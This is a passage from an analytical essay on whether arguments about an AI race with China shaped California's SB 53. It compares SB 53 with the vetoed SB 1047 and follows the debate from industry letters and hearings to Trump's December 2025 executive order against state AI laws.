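In a post that accompanied the letter on 12 August, OpenAI (2025) now imagined the Space Race being hindered by "state-by-state regulations impeding transistor innovation", and said that Chinese companies would benefit from "patchwork regulations". It mentioned some 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Lehane had urged Newsom to align California with the leading democracies, "including the US and EU", but the matching sentence in the post mentioned only standards that the US government was adopting. The post was presumably also meant for Washington, where the industry wanted Congress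 to override state laws.

The risk of a patchwork of state laws counts against a single Californian law only if other states are likely to pass different ones, and they might copy California's instead. Lehane himself wanted the state to create "a national model for states to follow", and said his company would consider being the first to sign up to a "California Approach".

In OpenAI's August 2024 letter, Jason Kwon opposed SB 1047 by name and mentioned China only in support of federal rules. A year later, Lehane accepted that California might have requirements and asked for an easier way to meet them, but he claimed that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies.

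R1 might explain the stronger language, although Lehane did not mention it. The change of president might also explain it. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reported that the Trump administration had repeatedly threatened to block state AI laws, citing competition with China, so a company that cited the same competition was using the administration's own reasoning.

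Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally", according to AI News. The quotation does not show which passages he meant, but a good candidate is the one about start-ups, where Lehane urged the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily. Wiener had already agreed in July to limit the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and in September legislators raised that threshold to $500 million for the main duties.

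### What did Andreessen Horowitz say this time?

In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead". The firm's reported comments on SB 53 did not name China. According to AI News, Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, and Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, instead warned in early September 2025 that state AI bills could violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause. The clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have read it as limiting the burdens states may place on that trade. This argument concerns which government may regulate, and its validity does not depend on China. Ramaswamy had made a similar objection to SB 1047.

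After Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said that "smart AI regulation can help us win the AI race" but that the federal government needed to lead (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). He presumably meant the race with China, but he did not say that SB 53 would cause the US to lose it.

McCune's actual complaint was about start-ups. He praised the law's "thoughtful provisions" for them but said that regulating how companies develop the technology risked "squeezing out startups" and entrenching the biggest firms. He told Reuters, in a comment quoted in GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, that the biggest danger was the precedent, because other states might follow and create "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that start-ups could not afford.

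SB 53 doesn't require even a short report from a start-up unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the worry makes sense only for laws that other states might pass later. Newsom had already signed the bill by then, and McCune was speaking mainly to Congress. He called recent conversations with the House and Senate about a federal standard "an encouraging step forward".

### Did Meta, Google and OpenAI oppose the bill?

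Accounts of the large developers' positions conflict. GovTech described Meta and OpenAI as among the "most vocal opponents" of SB 53, but the Assembly committee's September analysis lists neither among the registered opponents and does not list Google on either side. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, while OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path towards "harmonization with the federal government", as Lima-Strong reported. The final bill did allow a state office to recognise equivalent federal rules.

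GovTech may have been referring to money, since it also reported that the industry had put millions of dollars into political funds for friendly candidates. Large companies can also let their trade associations oppose a bill openly. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which count some of these developers as members, asked Newsom to veto the bill. When a company welcomes a law that its trade association had asked Newsom to veto, the company's statement is weak evidence of what it wanted beforehand.

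The Chamber of Progress warned in a letter that uncertainty about the bill's definitions "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad". It did not say which countries would gain, and it named no developer that was thinking of moving. The letter was also out of date, because the association attacked a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that the bill no longer contained after the July amendments. Even so, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared on 12 September for the last vote, quotes the letter at length as the case against the bill.

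The same association feared that publishing safety reports would erode "a developer's ability to maintain a competitive edge", here meaning an edge over other companies. CalChamber's coalition likewise urged legislators in July to take the industry's internal disagreements seriously "to avoid granting competitive advantages". In the SB 53 debate, "competition" usually meant competition between developers.

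### Why did Anthropic think the law would help companies compete?

Anthropic cited competition when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Without the law, it wrote in a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's September analysis, laboratories might have growing reasons to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". With the law, it wrote, they could compete on "a level playing field" while remaining open about dangerous capabilities. Senator Scott Wiener's office had used the same phrase in a press release that described the bill as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

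This is also a race argument, but the race is between AI labs. Each lab may be willing to spend time on safety but fear that a rival will not. If the law requires the same disclosures from every lab, none falls behind by making them.

However, the law levels the playing field only among companies it can reach. If the pressure to cut corners came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI would have the same reasons to hurry as before, and the law would bind them but, in practice, probably not DeepSeek. Anthropic did not discuss this case in its letter.

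SB 53 could be defended fairly well against the China argument, because it does not stop a company from weakening its safety framework. A large developer that makes an important change must publish the new version within 30 days and justify it. An American laboratory that believed it had to move faster because of China could therefore do so, as long as it said so openly. Nobody in the debate seems to have made this point, even though it bears directly on premise 2. SB 1047 would have been more vulnerable to the China argument because it banned risky releases.

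Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, so the law would require it to change little and would hold its competitors to similar standards. But the fact that developers already followed these practices also counts against premise 2, as it did with SB 1047.

Anthropic supported SB 53 more firmly than it had SB 1047 in 2024, when it told Newsom only that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Like OpenAI, it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but it did not want to wait for Congress. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that without a federal standard SB 53 was "a solid blueprint for AI governance that cannot be ignored",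 according to AI News. Anthropic had also mentioned "the United States' competitive edge in AI" in 2024, but the 2025 letter contains nothing similar.

### Did any legislator name China?

Nobody named China at the Assembly privacy committee's final hearing on SB 53, on 11 September. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that two Republican members did raise the problem of developers beyond California's reach.

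Diane Dixon, the vice-chair, asked whether people with bad intentions would "even care about following the law". She then worried that "nefarious actors from someplace in the world" might have revenue below $500 million, which would leave them "under the radar". This resembles the trade groups' use of DeepSeek. Dixon was concerned about who might cause a catastrophe and did not suggest that the United States would fall behind.

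Wiener answered that only a limited number of laboratories could afford to train models above the compute threshold, and that he did not want to burden a start-up as heavily as Google, Meta or OpenAI. He conceded that someone could always "go rogue". His answer is reasonable for small criminal groups, but it does not address a well-funded foreign laboratory that builds a powerful model and has no reason to care what California requires.

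Joe Patterson then asked how the law would apply to companies outside the state that "may not even do business in California". Wiener said that it applied to anyone doing business there and so did not put Californian companies at a disadvantage. As far as he knew, all the relevant developers did business in the state, though he was evidently thinking of the large American laboratories. He had given the same answer about SB 1047, but doing business in California is not part of either bill's definition of a developer. His answer also did not address the companies Patterson had asked about.

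Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, returned to Dixon's question in her closing remarks. She said dangerous actors were not going to "raise their hand", which was why whistleblowers needed protection. However, California can do little to protect whistleblowers in China.

Wiener came closer to a race argument when Dixon asked how legislators could know that they would not stifle innovation. He said that if the state did nothing and "something goes badly awry", there would be a strong reaction that could suppress innovation. He could have added that a panicked ban after an accident would delay the United States far more in its race with China than a reporting rule would, but he spoke only of innovation.

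The rival mentioned at the hearing was New York. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, spoke for CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. She said about 200 researchers were already using a similar cluster in New York. Stanford, she said, had only 300 of the specialised chips that large models need, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She also cited a state commission's view that California should achieve some "technological independence". Olle argued that a few companies had too much of the computing power. She did not present CalCompute as a way to keep up with China, although, as in 2024, it would have suited that argument.

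The Senate's floor analysis of 12 September does not mention China either. Members may have raised it in speeches or in private, but the staff who summarised the debate for legislators evidently did not consider it a main argument.

### Why was the opposition milder than in 2024?

Opponents made little argument against the bill at the September hearing. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber promised to "keep it very brief", thanked Wiener for his work and referred the committee to her coalition's letter. Representatives of TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress then endorsed her comments in a sentence or two each. Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

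Most of those who had used the argument in 2024 now used it differently or left it out:

| Who | On SB 1047, 2024 | On SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal rules would help the US stay ahead of China | Chinese companies will gain from inconsistent state rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The bill would let China take the lead | Federal leadership is needed, and smart regulation can help win "the AI race" |
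| CCIA and its partners | "Other countries" would dominate AI | DeepSeek shows that small developers can be dangerous, and "foreign adversaries" might obtain safety reports |
| Anthropic | Mentioned the US "competitive edge" | A common rule lets laboratories compete without cutting safety |
| Wiener | Did not mention China in his main replies | Did not mention China at the September hearing |

Only OpenAI clearly made the China argument more forcefully over SB 53 than over SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz softened it, at least in its reported comments on the bill, and CCIA replaced a warning about foreign dominance with one about risk. This is surprising because DeepSeek's R1 should have made the argument more persuasive.

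The most likely explanation is that SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 had. A delay does more harm when the race is closer, but SB 53 was likely to cause so little delay that this hardly mattered. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "respect for technical reality" and its restraint, according to AI News. Daylami's coalition also told Wiener that the amendments had made "meaningful improvements", though it asked for more.

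Newsom's working group also changed what opponents could argue. Fei-Fei Li, the best-known academic critic of SB 1047, was one of its three leaders, and Wiener could present SB 53 as carrying out its recommendations. CalChamber's coalition therefore had to argue that the bill should follow the group's report more closely. The coalition's use of DeepSeek fits this strategy, because it could quote the governor's own experts. The report recommended more transparency, so it would have been harder to find a warning in it that China would win.

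The large developers also had less to lose. They already published safety documents, and OpenAI had promised to sign a European code that it described as similar to California's proposals. That made it hard for OpenAI to claim that SB 53 would cripple it, and Lehane's letter is mostly about duplication. Start-up founders had written some of the most alarmed letters of 2024, but SB 53 applied to almost no start-ups.

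Despite its mild testimony, the industry was still trying to defeat SB 53. GovTech described a costly lobbying effort late in the session, and two trade associations asked for a veto. But companies that wanted to be free of state rules altogether had more to gain from Congress than from a Sacramento committee. China was also a more useful argument in Congress, because its members are responsible for the country's position and not just California's.

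## Did the China argument make SB 53 narrower?

SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. A lighter law would appeal to people worried about China, but also to people worried about start-ups, legal costs or a second veto. The official documents that explain SB 53 mostly credit the working group report, and none of them gives competition with China as a reason for leaving something out.

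Wiener built SB 53 up from a placeholder rather than cutting SB 1047 down. The version he introduced in January 2025 only stated an intention to legislate. At the end of February he added whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, and in July he added the duties on safety documents and incidents. The bill grew in the months after DeepSeek released R1, when opponents had their best evidence of a close race. This counts against the idea that fear of China shrank the bill, although it could still have kept Wiener from adding more.

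### What changed between the two bills

The table compares SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, with the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted. The last column gives any reason stated in SB 53's findings, in the final analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, or in the governor's signing message and press release. "None found" means these documents give no reason, though legislators may still have had one.

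| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as enacted | Documented reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations; a state agency would have updated the figure from 2027 | More than 10^26 operations; only legislators can change it | None found |
| Money test | Training computation costing more than $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties; no cost test | To avoid burdening smaller companies |
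| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at an unreasonable risk | None, but large developers must follow their own framework | To carry out the working group's recommendations through transparency |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None found |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework must cover the use of outside assessors | None found |
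| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for a repeat, if there was harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | None found |
| Oversight body | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None; the Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions | None found |
| Cluster-customer checks | Identity, payment and purpose | None | None found |
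| Safety frameworks | A protocol with measures strong enough to meet the duty of care | A published account of the developer's own approach | The working group's case for transparency |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger | The working group favoured reporting; none found for the longer deadline |
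| Whistleblower protection | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks | Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks | The working group favoured protection; none found for the smaller group |
| CalCompute | Plan due by 1 January 2026 | Plan due by 1 January 2027 | None found |

The documents explain what SB 53 contains much better than what it omits. According to the floor analysis, the bill takes "a narrower, transparency-focused approach" and does not dictate safety standards. That approach explains why the bill has no duty of care, but not why legislators dropped audits or customer checks, which would produce information about developers and their customers.

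SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had objected in his veto message to selecting models by their cost and computation. The revenue threshold arguably worsened the problem he described, since the fuller duties now depend on the company's size as well as the model's. Legislators partly conceded his point in the findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

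SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in some respects. SB 1047's cost test would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper, because a training run of 10^26 operations might eventually cost less than $100 million. SB 53 has no such test, and it counts later retraining by the developer towards a model's computing total. It also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

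One change conflicts with the argument that safety rules protect the American lead. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only once the theft has resulted in death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and quietly kept them, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California.

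### What would a violation have cost?

SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if the computation for its training run cost more than $100 million. For a model just above that threshold, the maximum penalty would have been about $10 million for a first violation (10 percent of the cost) and about $30 million for a later one (30 percent). The Attorney General could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost.

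The gap in penalties widens as models cost more to train. For a $1 billion training run, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones, while the limit under SB 53 would still be $1 million. SB 53's penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any of them. Frontier developers with less revenue face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to publish their short report or notify the state of incidents.

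When nobody has been hurt, however, SB 53 is the stricter bill. SB 1047's percentage penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that only failed to publish its safety protocol might have faced a court order but no such penalty. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for that failure alone. A company that also hid an incident and lied about its framework could owe $3 million.

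So SB 53 punishes poor disclosure, while SB 1047 reserved its heaviest penalties for dangerous conduct. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. This matters for premise 2, the claim that the bill would slow American developers, because a company deciding whether to release a risky model has much less to fear from SB 53 and so less reason to wait.

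### The working group report

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Their group circulated a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 18 March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The California Governor's Office (2025) said the final version took account of public comments on the draft. The report did not argue for or against any particular bill.

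The report argues that if legislators act on limited evidence, their rules may be useless, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to prevent the harm. It therefore favors transparency rules, which produce evidence. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, but they disclose little of it. In a 2024 index of major developers, the average transparency score was 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on measures to reduce risk and 15 percent on the effects of models after release.

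Bommasani and colleagues supported this with two historical examples. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly casting doubt on them, and oil companies did much the same with climate change. The report's lesson is that a company with private knowledge of a risk has reasons to keep quiet, and that outsiders should be able to check what it says. The report describes this approach as "trust but verify". It doesn't accuse AI companies of behaving as the tobacco and oil companies did.

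Several parts of SB 53 follow the report closely. Large developers must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", a phrase that also appears in the report's passage on security. They must also cover the risks of using models internally, which the report discusses. The report recommended whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. In the floor analysis, the bill's sponsors matched its duties one by one to four of the report's recommendations. Wiener added most of these duties three weeks after the final report came out.

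SB 53 matches the report least on verification. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency is often insufficient without independent checks, and they listed third-party evaluation among the main tools. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it approaches using outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it doesn't require the developer to hire any. If anything, the report was an argument for keeping an audit requirement, so it can't be the reason SB 53 lacks one.

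The report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to decide first what a rule is for, and to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. It also cautions against thresholds based on a developer's size, a point the trade groups raised when they objected to the revenue threshold. SB 53 follows the advice about adjustment only weakly. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

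The report's discussion of DeepSeek helps explain why a fixed training threshold might become outdated. R1 showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computation than before. It was also one of several models that improved by using more computation while answering questions, which the training threshold doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues used R1 to make a technical point about how models were changing, but opponents could have used the same facts to argue that the race was close.

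### Did the report discuss competition with China?

The report lists eight noteworthy frontier models from March 2025, three of them Chinese: DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S. This supports premise 1, that the race is close enough for small delays to matter, though the report doesn't draw that conclusion from the list. Appearing on the same list also doesn't mean that the models were equally good.

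Bommasani and colleagues name China, along with the EU and the United Kingdom, among the governments beginning to set global standards for frontier AI. That bears on premise 3, the claim that Chinese developers would escape the burden, because a developer that faces rules at home is not simply free to ignore safety. They do not discuss there how heavy China's rules are.

In the report, Bommasani and colleagues argued that good safety rules help the United States compete. They wrote that safety failures could "fundamentally undermine the credibility of U.S. AI offerings" while other countries were choosing which AI to adopt. If foreign customers trust American models more, American companies sell more of them. Bruce Reed, the head of AI at Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, said in Wiener's September release that for America to "win the AI race", Americans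 need to know and trust that AI is safe.

This is plausible for customers who have a choice and care about reliability. The historical evidence in the report is weaker. It says that American competitiveness has always benefited from high standards of quality and safety, and cites consumer internet services as one of the Californian technologies that strengthened the country. But the report also describes serious security flaws in the early internet that nobody fixed in time, and the internet made American companies dominant despite them.

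The report's seat belt example has a different problem. The report says that national seat belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones, as one would expect, since the laws covered every new car sold in the country, including imports. The China race argument concerns a rule that binds American developers but not their rivals. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they noted that a government can enforce seat belt rules within its borders more easily than rules on computing.

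Ion Stoica, who had predicted that SB 1047 would let Chinese open models overtake American ones, reviewed the March draft. So did Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Miles Brundage, who later attacked OpenAI's letter on state rules. Stoica had a chance to press his concern about open models, as did reviewers with the opposite view, but the acknowledgements don't record what any of them said.

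### The amendments of July and September

The main duties on developers dated from July, but the floor analysis lists nearly all the duties as September amendments because it compares the final bill with the Senate's version from May. Readers can still see some of what changed, because the analysis quotes letters, and a statement from Wiener's office, that describe an earlier version.

In that version, developers reported incidents to the Attorney General, who could also change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The final law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and leaves the definition to the legislature. Companies would probably prefer both changes, because the Attorney General is the official who can sue them and because a regulator can act faster than legislators. Cost may also have played a part. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General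 runs, had said it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year, which it could not absorb.

The sponsors also cited a provision based on the report's call for transparency into "safety cases", the arguments developers use to justify their safety decisions. In the enacted text, that paragraph instead lets developers publish the required information in a larger document, such as the technical description they already issue with a new model. Legislators seem to have removed the safety case requirement or folded it into the general duty to summarise risk assessments.

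When legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million in September, they apparently also widened the law slightly by giving smaller developers above the compute threshold a few reporting duties. The stated reason for the revenue threshold was to avoid burdening smaller companies. OpenAI also asked for leniency towards small developers, but only after Wiener had agreed to the first version of the threshold.

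Other requests failed. The Chamber of Progress complained that "evasion of human control" was too abstract to count as a catastrophic risk, but the definition still includes a model's escape from control. The group also objected to having to describe and justify redactions. Legislators kept that requirement but let companies say less when the explanation would itself reveal sensitive information.

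Newsom's administration also took part in the drafting. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". A year earlier, he had complained that the governor's office did not engage with him on SB 1047. The governor's staff probably asked for some of the changes, but Wiener didn't say which ones or why. If the China argument did narrow SB 53, it could have done so in his talks with them.

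### Can federal rules stand in for California's?

SB 53 lets federal incident-reporting standards replace the state's, which is part of what OpenAI had asked for in August. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and as long as it does, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard need not require any report to California. A developer that breaks the federal standard it has chosen violates state law, even if the standard was only voluntary guidance.

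OpenAI had wanted much more than this. Its proposal covered the state's rules generally and would have accepted the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency in their place. SB 53 does not recognise European rules as a substitute, and an agreement between one company and an agency probably does not count as one of the federal laws, regulations or guidance documents it allows. A developer that uses the federal route must still publish its framework and reports on new models, submit summaries of internal risks and protect whistleblowers.

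Wiener's September release suggests one reason to reject the European option. Under the EU's AI Act, companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish a less detailed version. If California had accepted the European documents instead, it would have lost the public disclosure that the working group recommended.

OpenAI's spokesperson publicly welcomed the law on the condition that it was "implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The condition is sensible because the clause has no effect until the Office of Emergency Services designates a federal standard.

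This clause is the part of SB 53 most likely to have come from the China argument. OpenAI asked for recognition of federal arrangements, cited Chinese competitors in the same letter, and got a small part of what it wanted. But the working group had already recommended in June that California align its rules with those of other jurisdictions to reduce duplicated work, and it gave no reason involving China. Avoiding duplicate paperwork would have been reason enough to want the clause.

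### The signing message

Newsom did not mention China when he signed SB 53. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that California had produced "more leading AI companies than any other region on the planet". He had made a similar boast in the veto message before raising his objections, but this time he said the state's position gave it "a unique opportunity to provide a blueprint" for AI policy beyond its borders. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer on the law, *California's SB 53*, describes this as a blueprint for other states.

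Newsom said that SB 53 balanced innovation with public safety, but he treated California's lead as secure and did not warn that stricter rules would endanger it. Nor did he praise the law for being light enough not to slow American developers, as he could have if he had been worried that they were losing their lead.

He mentioned national security twice. First he wrote that the law would help the state act quickly to protect "public safety, cybersecurity, and national security". Later he said that oversight of AI safety, particularly on national security, "involves joint work with the federal government". This brought him closer to the view of OpenAI and the members of Congress who had wanted to leave the subject to the federal government. In the veto message he had insisted that California had a role, but had put less emphasis on sharing it.

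Most of the rest of the message concerns federal standards. Newsom promised that if Washington adopted protections at least as strong as California's, the state would align its own rules with them so that companies did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) described the promise as his response to a possible federal attempt to override state law. The promise also resembles OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent standards, but it leaves out OpenAI's point about Chinese companies.

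The press release discusses competition more, but the rivals it names are other American states. It reports that California had 15.7 percent of the country's AI job advertisements in 2024, ahead of Texas with 8.8 percent and New York with 5.8 percent. It also repeats that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. The closest it comes to mentioning a race with China is a joint statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who said that AI policy should continue "keeping America at the forefront of technology". They were praising the law, so they evidently thought it was compatible with that aim.

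### Which changes fit the China argument?

The working group report best explains the duties in SB 53. The wording often matches, the timing fits, and both Wiener and the legislature said they were following it. The veto message explains less. Newsom had asked for evidence-based rules that could adapt as the technology changed, and the reporting duties and annual review answer that request. But he had also called for severe consequences for bad actors and complained that SB 1047 didn't cover smaller models. SB 53's $1 million penalty cap and $500 million revenue threshold are hard to explain as responses to those points.

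Neither source explains why SB 53 lacks audits, a shutdown duty and larger penalties. These omissions all reduce the burden on developers, which a legislator afraid of China or of losing companies to Texas would have wanted. Wiener also needed Newsom's signature, which he had failed to get for a heavier bill.

The narrowing had also begun before SB 53. SB 1047 originally required a developer to make a "positive safety determination" that its model lacked hazardous capabilities, as Lima-Strong recounts. Later versions required reasonable assurance, then reasonable care, and SB 53 has no duty of care. Opponents had attacked the earlier standards as vague and risky for companies, and legislators could have kept narrowing the requirements without considering foreign competition.

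Changes that fit only one of the two motives are more informative. If legislators had feared losing a race at the frontier, they should have been most lenient with the largest laboratories, which are the ones in that race. Instead, SB 53 places its fuller duties on those laboratories and uses a revenue threshold to protect smaller companies. Small developers do matter for open-weight models, as a defender of the China argument could point out, but few companies with less than $500 million in revenue train models using more than 10^26 operations.

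The customer checks would have hindered secret Chinese training runs in American data centres while placing very little burden on the laboratories. Someone concerned mainly about China had good reason to keep them, along with the duty to report stolen weights, but someone who wanted the lightest possible law, or one confined to transparency about developers, had reason to drop both. Their absence suggests that competition with China was not the main consideration, although people who use the China race argument often care more about speed than about theft.

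The new grounds for redaction are slight evidence that the China argument did make SB 53 narrower. SB 1047 allowed developers to withhold information to protect public safety, trade secrets or material that was confidential by law. SB 53 adds cybersecurity and the national security of the United States. CalChamber and its partners had warned that foreign adversaries might exploit what companies disclosed, so the additions may be a concession to these groups. But the working group had also mentioned the national security risks of disclosure, and keeping a weapons test secret is sensible whether or not there is a race.

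The China argument's influence is hardest to judge on open-weight models. SB 53 drops the duty of care that gave companies a reason not to release their weights. Stoica's prediction, the most specific China argument of 2024, depended on that reason. Dropping the duty also addresses Li's objection on behalf of students and universities, and the start-ups' fear of being sued for what other people do with their models. Stoica, Li and the start-ups all wanted the same provision gone, so its absence can't show which of them persuaded Wiener.

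## How was the argument used in Washington to override California's law?

Developers had little to complain about in SB 53 itself. Their stronger complaint was that other states would pass laws too, and that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a way that one set would not. The California legislature could not prevent that, but federal pre-emption could, so opponents of state rules took the China race argument to Congress and the White House.

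The delay from fifty state laws would depend on how much they differ. Suppose complying with one state's law takes a developer *t* weeks. Complying with fifty could take up to 50*t* weeks if every state has different requirements, but the total would stay close to *t* if they all require nearly the same documents, because the developer can reuse its safety framework.

The duplication argument also doesn't establish what should replace the state laws. A strict national law, a weak one, or a ban on state laws with nothing in their place would end the duplication equally well.

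### The moratorium of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Republican senators led by Ted Cruz of Texas made the first serious attempt to override state AI laws. They tried to add a ten-year moratorium on such laws, with little to replace them, to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), supporters softened the proposal before the vote by calling it a "temporary pause", tying it to federal broadband money, and trying to exempt state laws on children's online safety.

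In 2025, the Trump administration repeatedly cited competition with China when it threatened to block state AI laws. The proposed moratorium on those laws still failed after last-minute hesitation from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

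The margin overstates the opposition. Several senators had proposed the moratorium, so most of its supporters must have voted to strike it once they knew it would lose. But the vote does show that the argument could not keep a majority behind the moratorium, even in a Republican-controlled Senate. The timing also mattered for California, because Wiener added the main disclosure duties to SB 53 a week later.

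Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported that Trump's officials and Republican lawmakers tried again in December, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed again. One would expect an argument about a foreign rival to do best in a defence bill. Some of the resistance came from Republicans, and *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentioned a significant backlash from the party's governors.

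### What did the executive order say about competition?

After failing twice to override state AI laws through Congress, Trump signed an executive order against them on 11 December 2025. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, though the order never names China. He wrote that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win, and that excessive state regulation stood in the way.

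Trump complained that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", increasingly make companies build ideological bias into their models, and sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. The first complaint is premise 2 of the China race argument, that the rules slow American developers down. The second has little to do with a race, because avoiding discrimination against protected groups may make a model better or worse but doesn't obviously delay it.

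Trump and his officials spoke freely about China at the signing ceremony. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that "it is pass/fail versus China", according to Bloomberg Law. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported that Trump said there would be only one winner, probably the United States or China, and added that "right now, we're winning by a lot".

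This is an odd thing to say in support of the order, because Premise 1 requires a race close enough for small delays to matter. A country that is winning by a lot can be delayed a little and stay ahead. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said at the same ceremony that states had already passed over 100 AI laws. The United States had evidently built its large lead while the states were passing them. Trump could answer that the harm lay ahead, since many of the laws were new and SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but he would then need to estimate that harm, and he offered no estimate.

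Trump also described China's advantage differently from opponents of the California bills, who had said that Chinese developers would escape the burden. He said that China's central government gives its companies a single place to go for approval, according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). "China is unified because they have one vote", he said, meaning President Xi Jinping's, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025). On this account, Chinese companies still need government approval but have to seek it only once.

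That would be a good argument for a single American regulator, but the order did not create one. The argument is also hard to apply to SB 53. Trump warned that companies might have to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states", but SB 53 requires no approval from anyone.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described the order as the result of months of lobbying led by OpenAI and Google. OpenAI had welcomed SB 53 less than three months before the order, but evidently also worked to have state laws displaced. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI had always said it preferred federal rules.

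Critics mostly answered on other grounds. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that Congress had already rejected the policy twice, and Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a reward for "Big Tech". Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a bill to deny the order federal funds. In these statements they disputed who should decide but not the claim about the race, which supporters of SB 1047 had also left undisputed in 2024.

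### What can the order do without Congress?

An executive order cannot pre-empt a state law, and this one doesn't claim to. It tells federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
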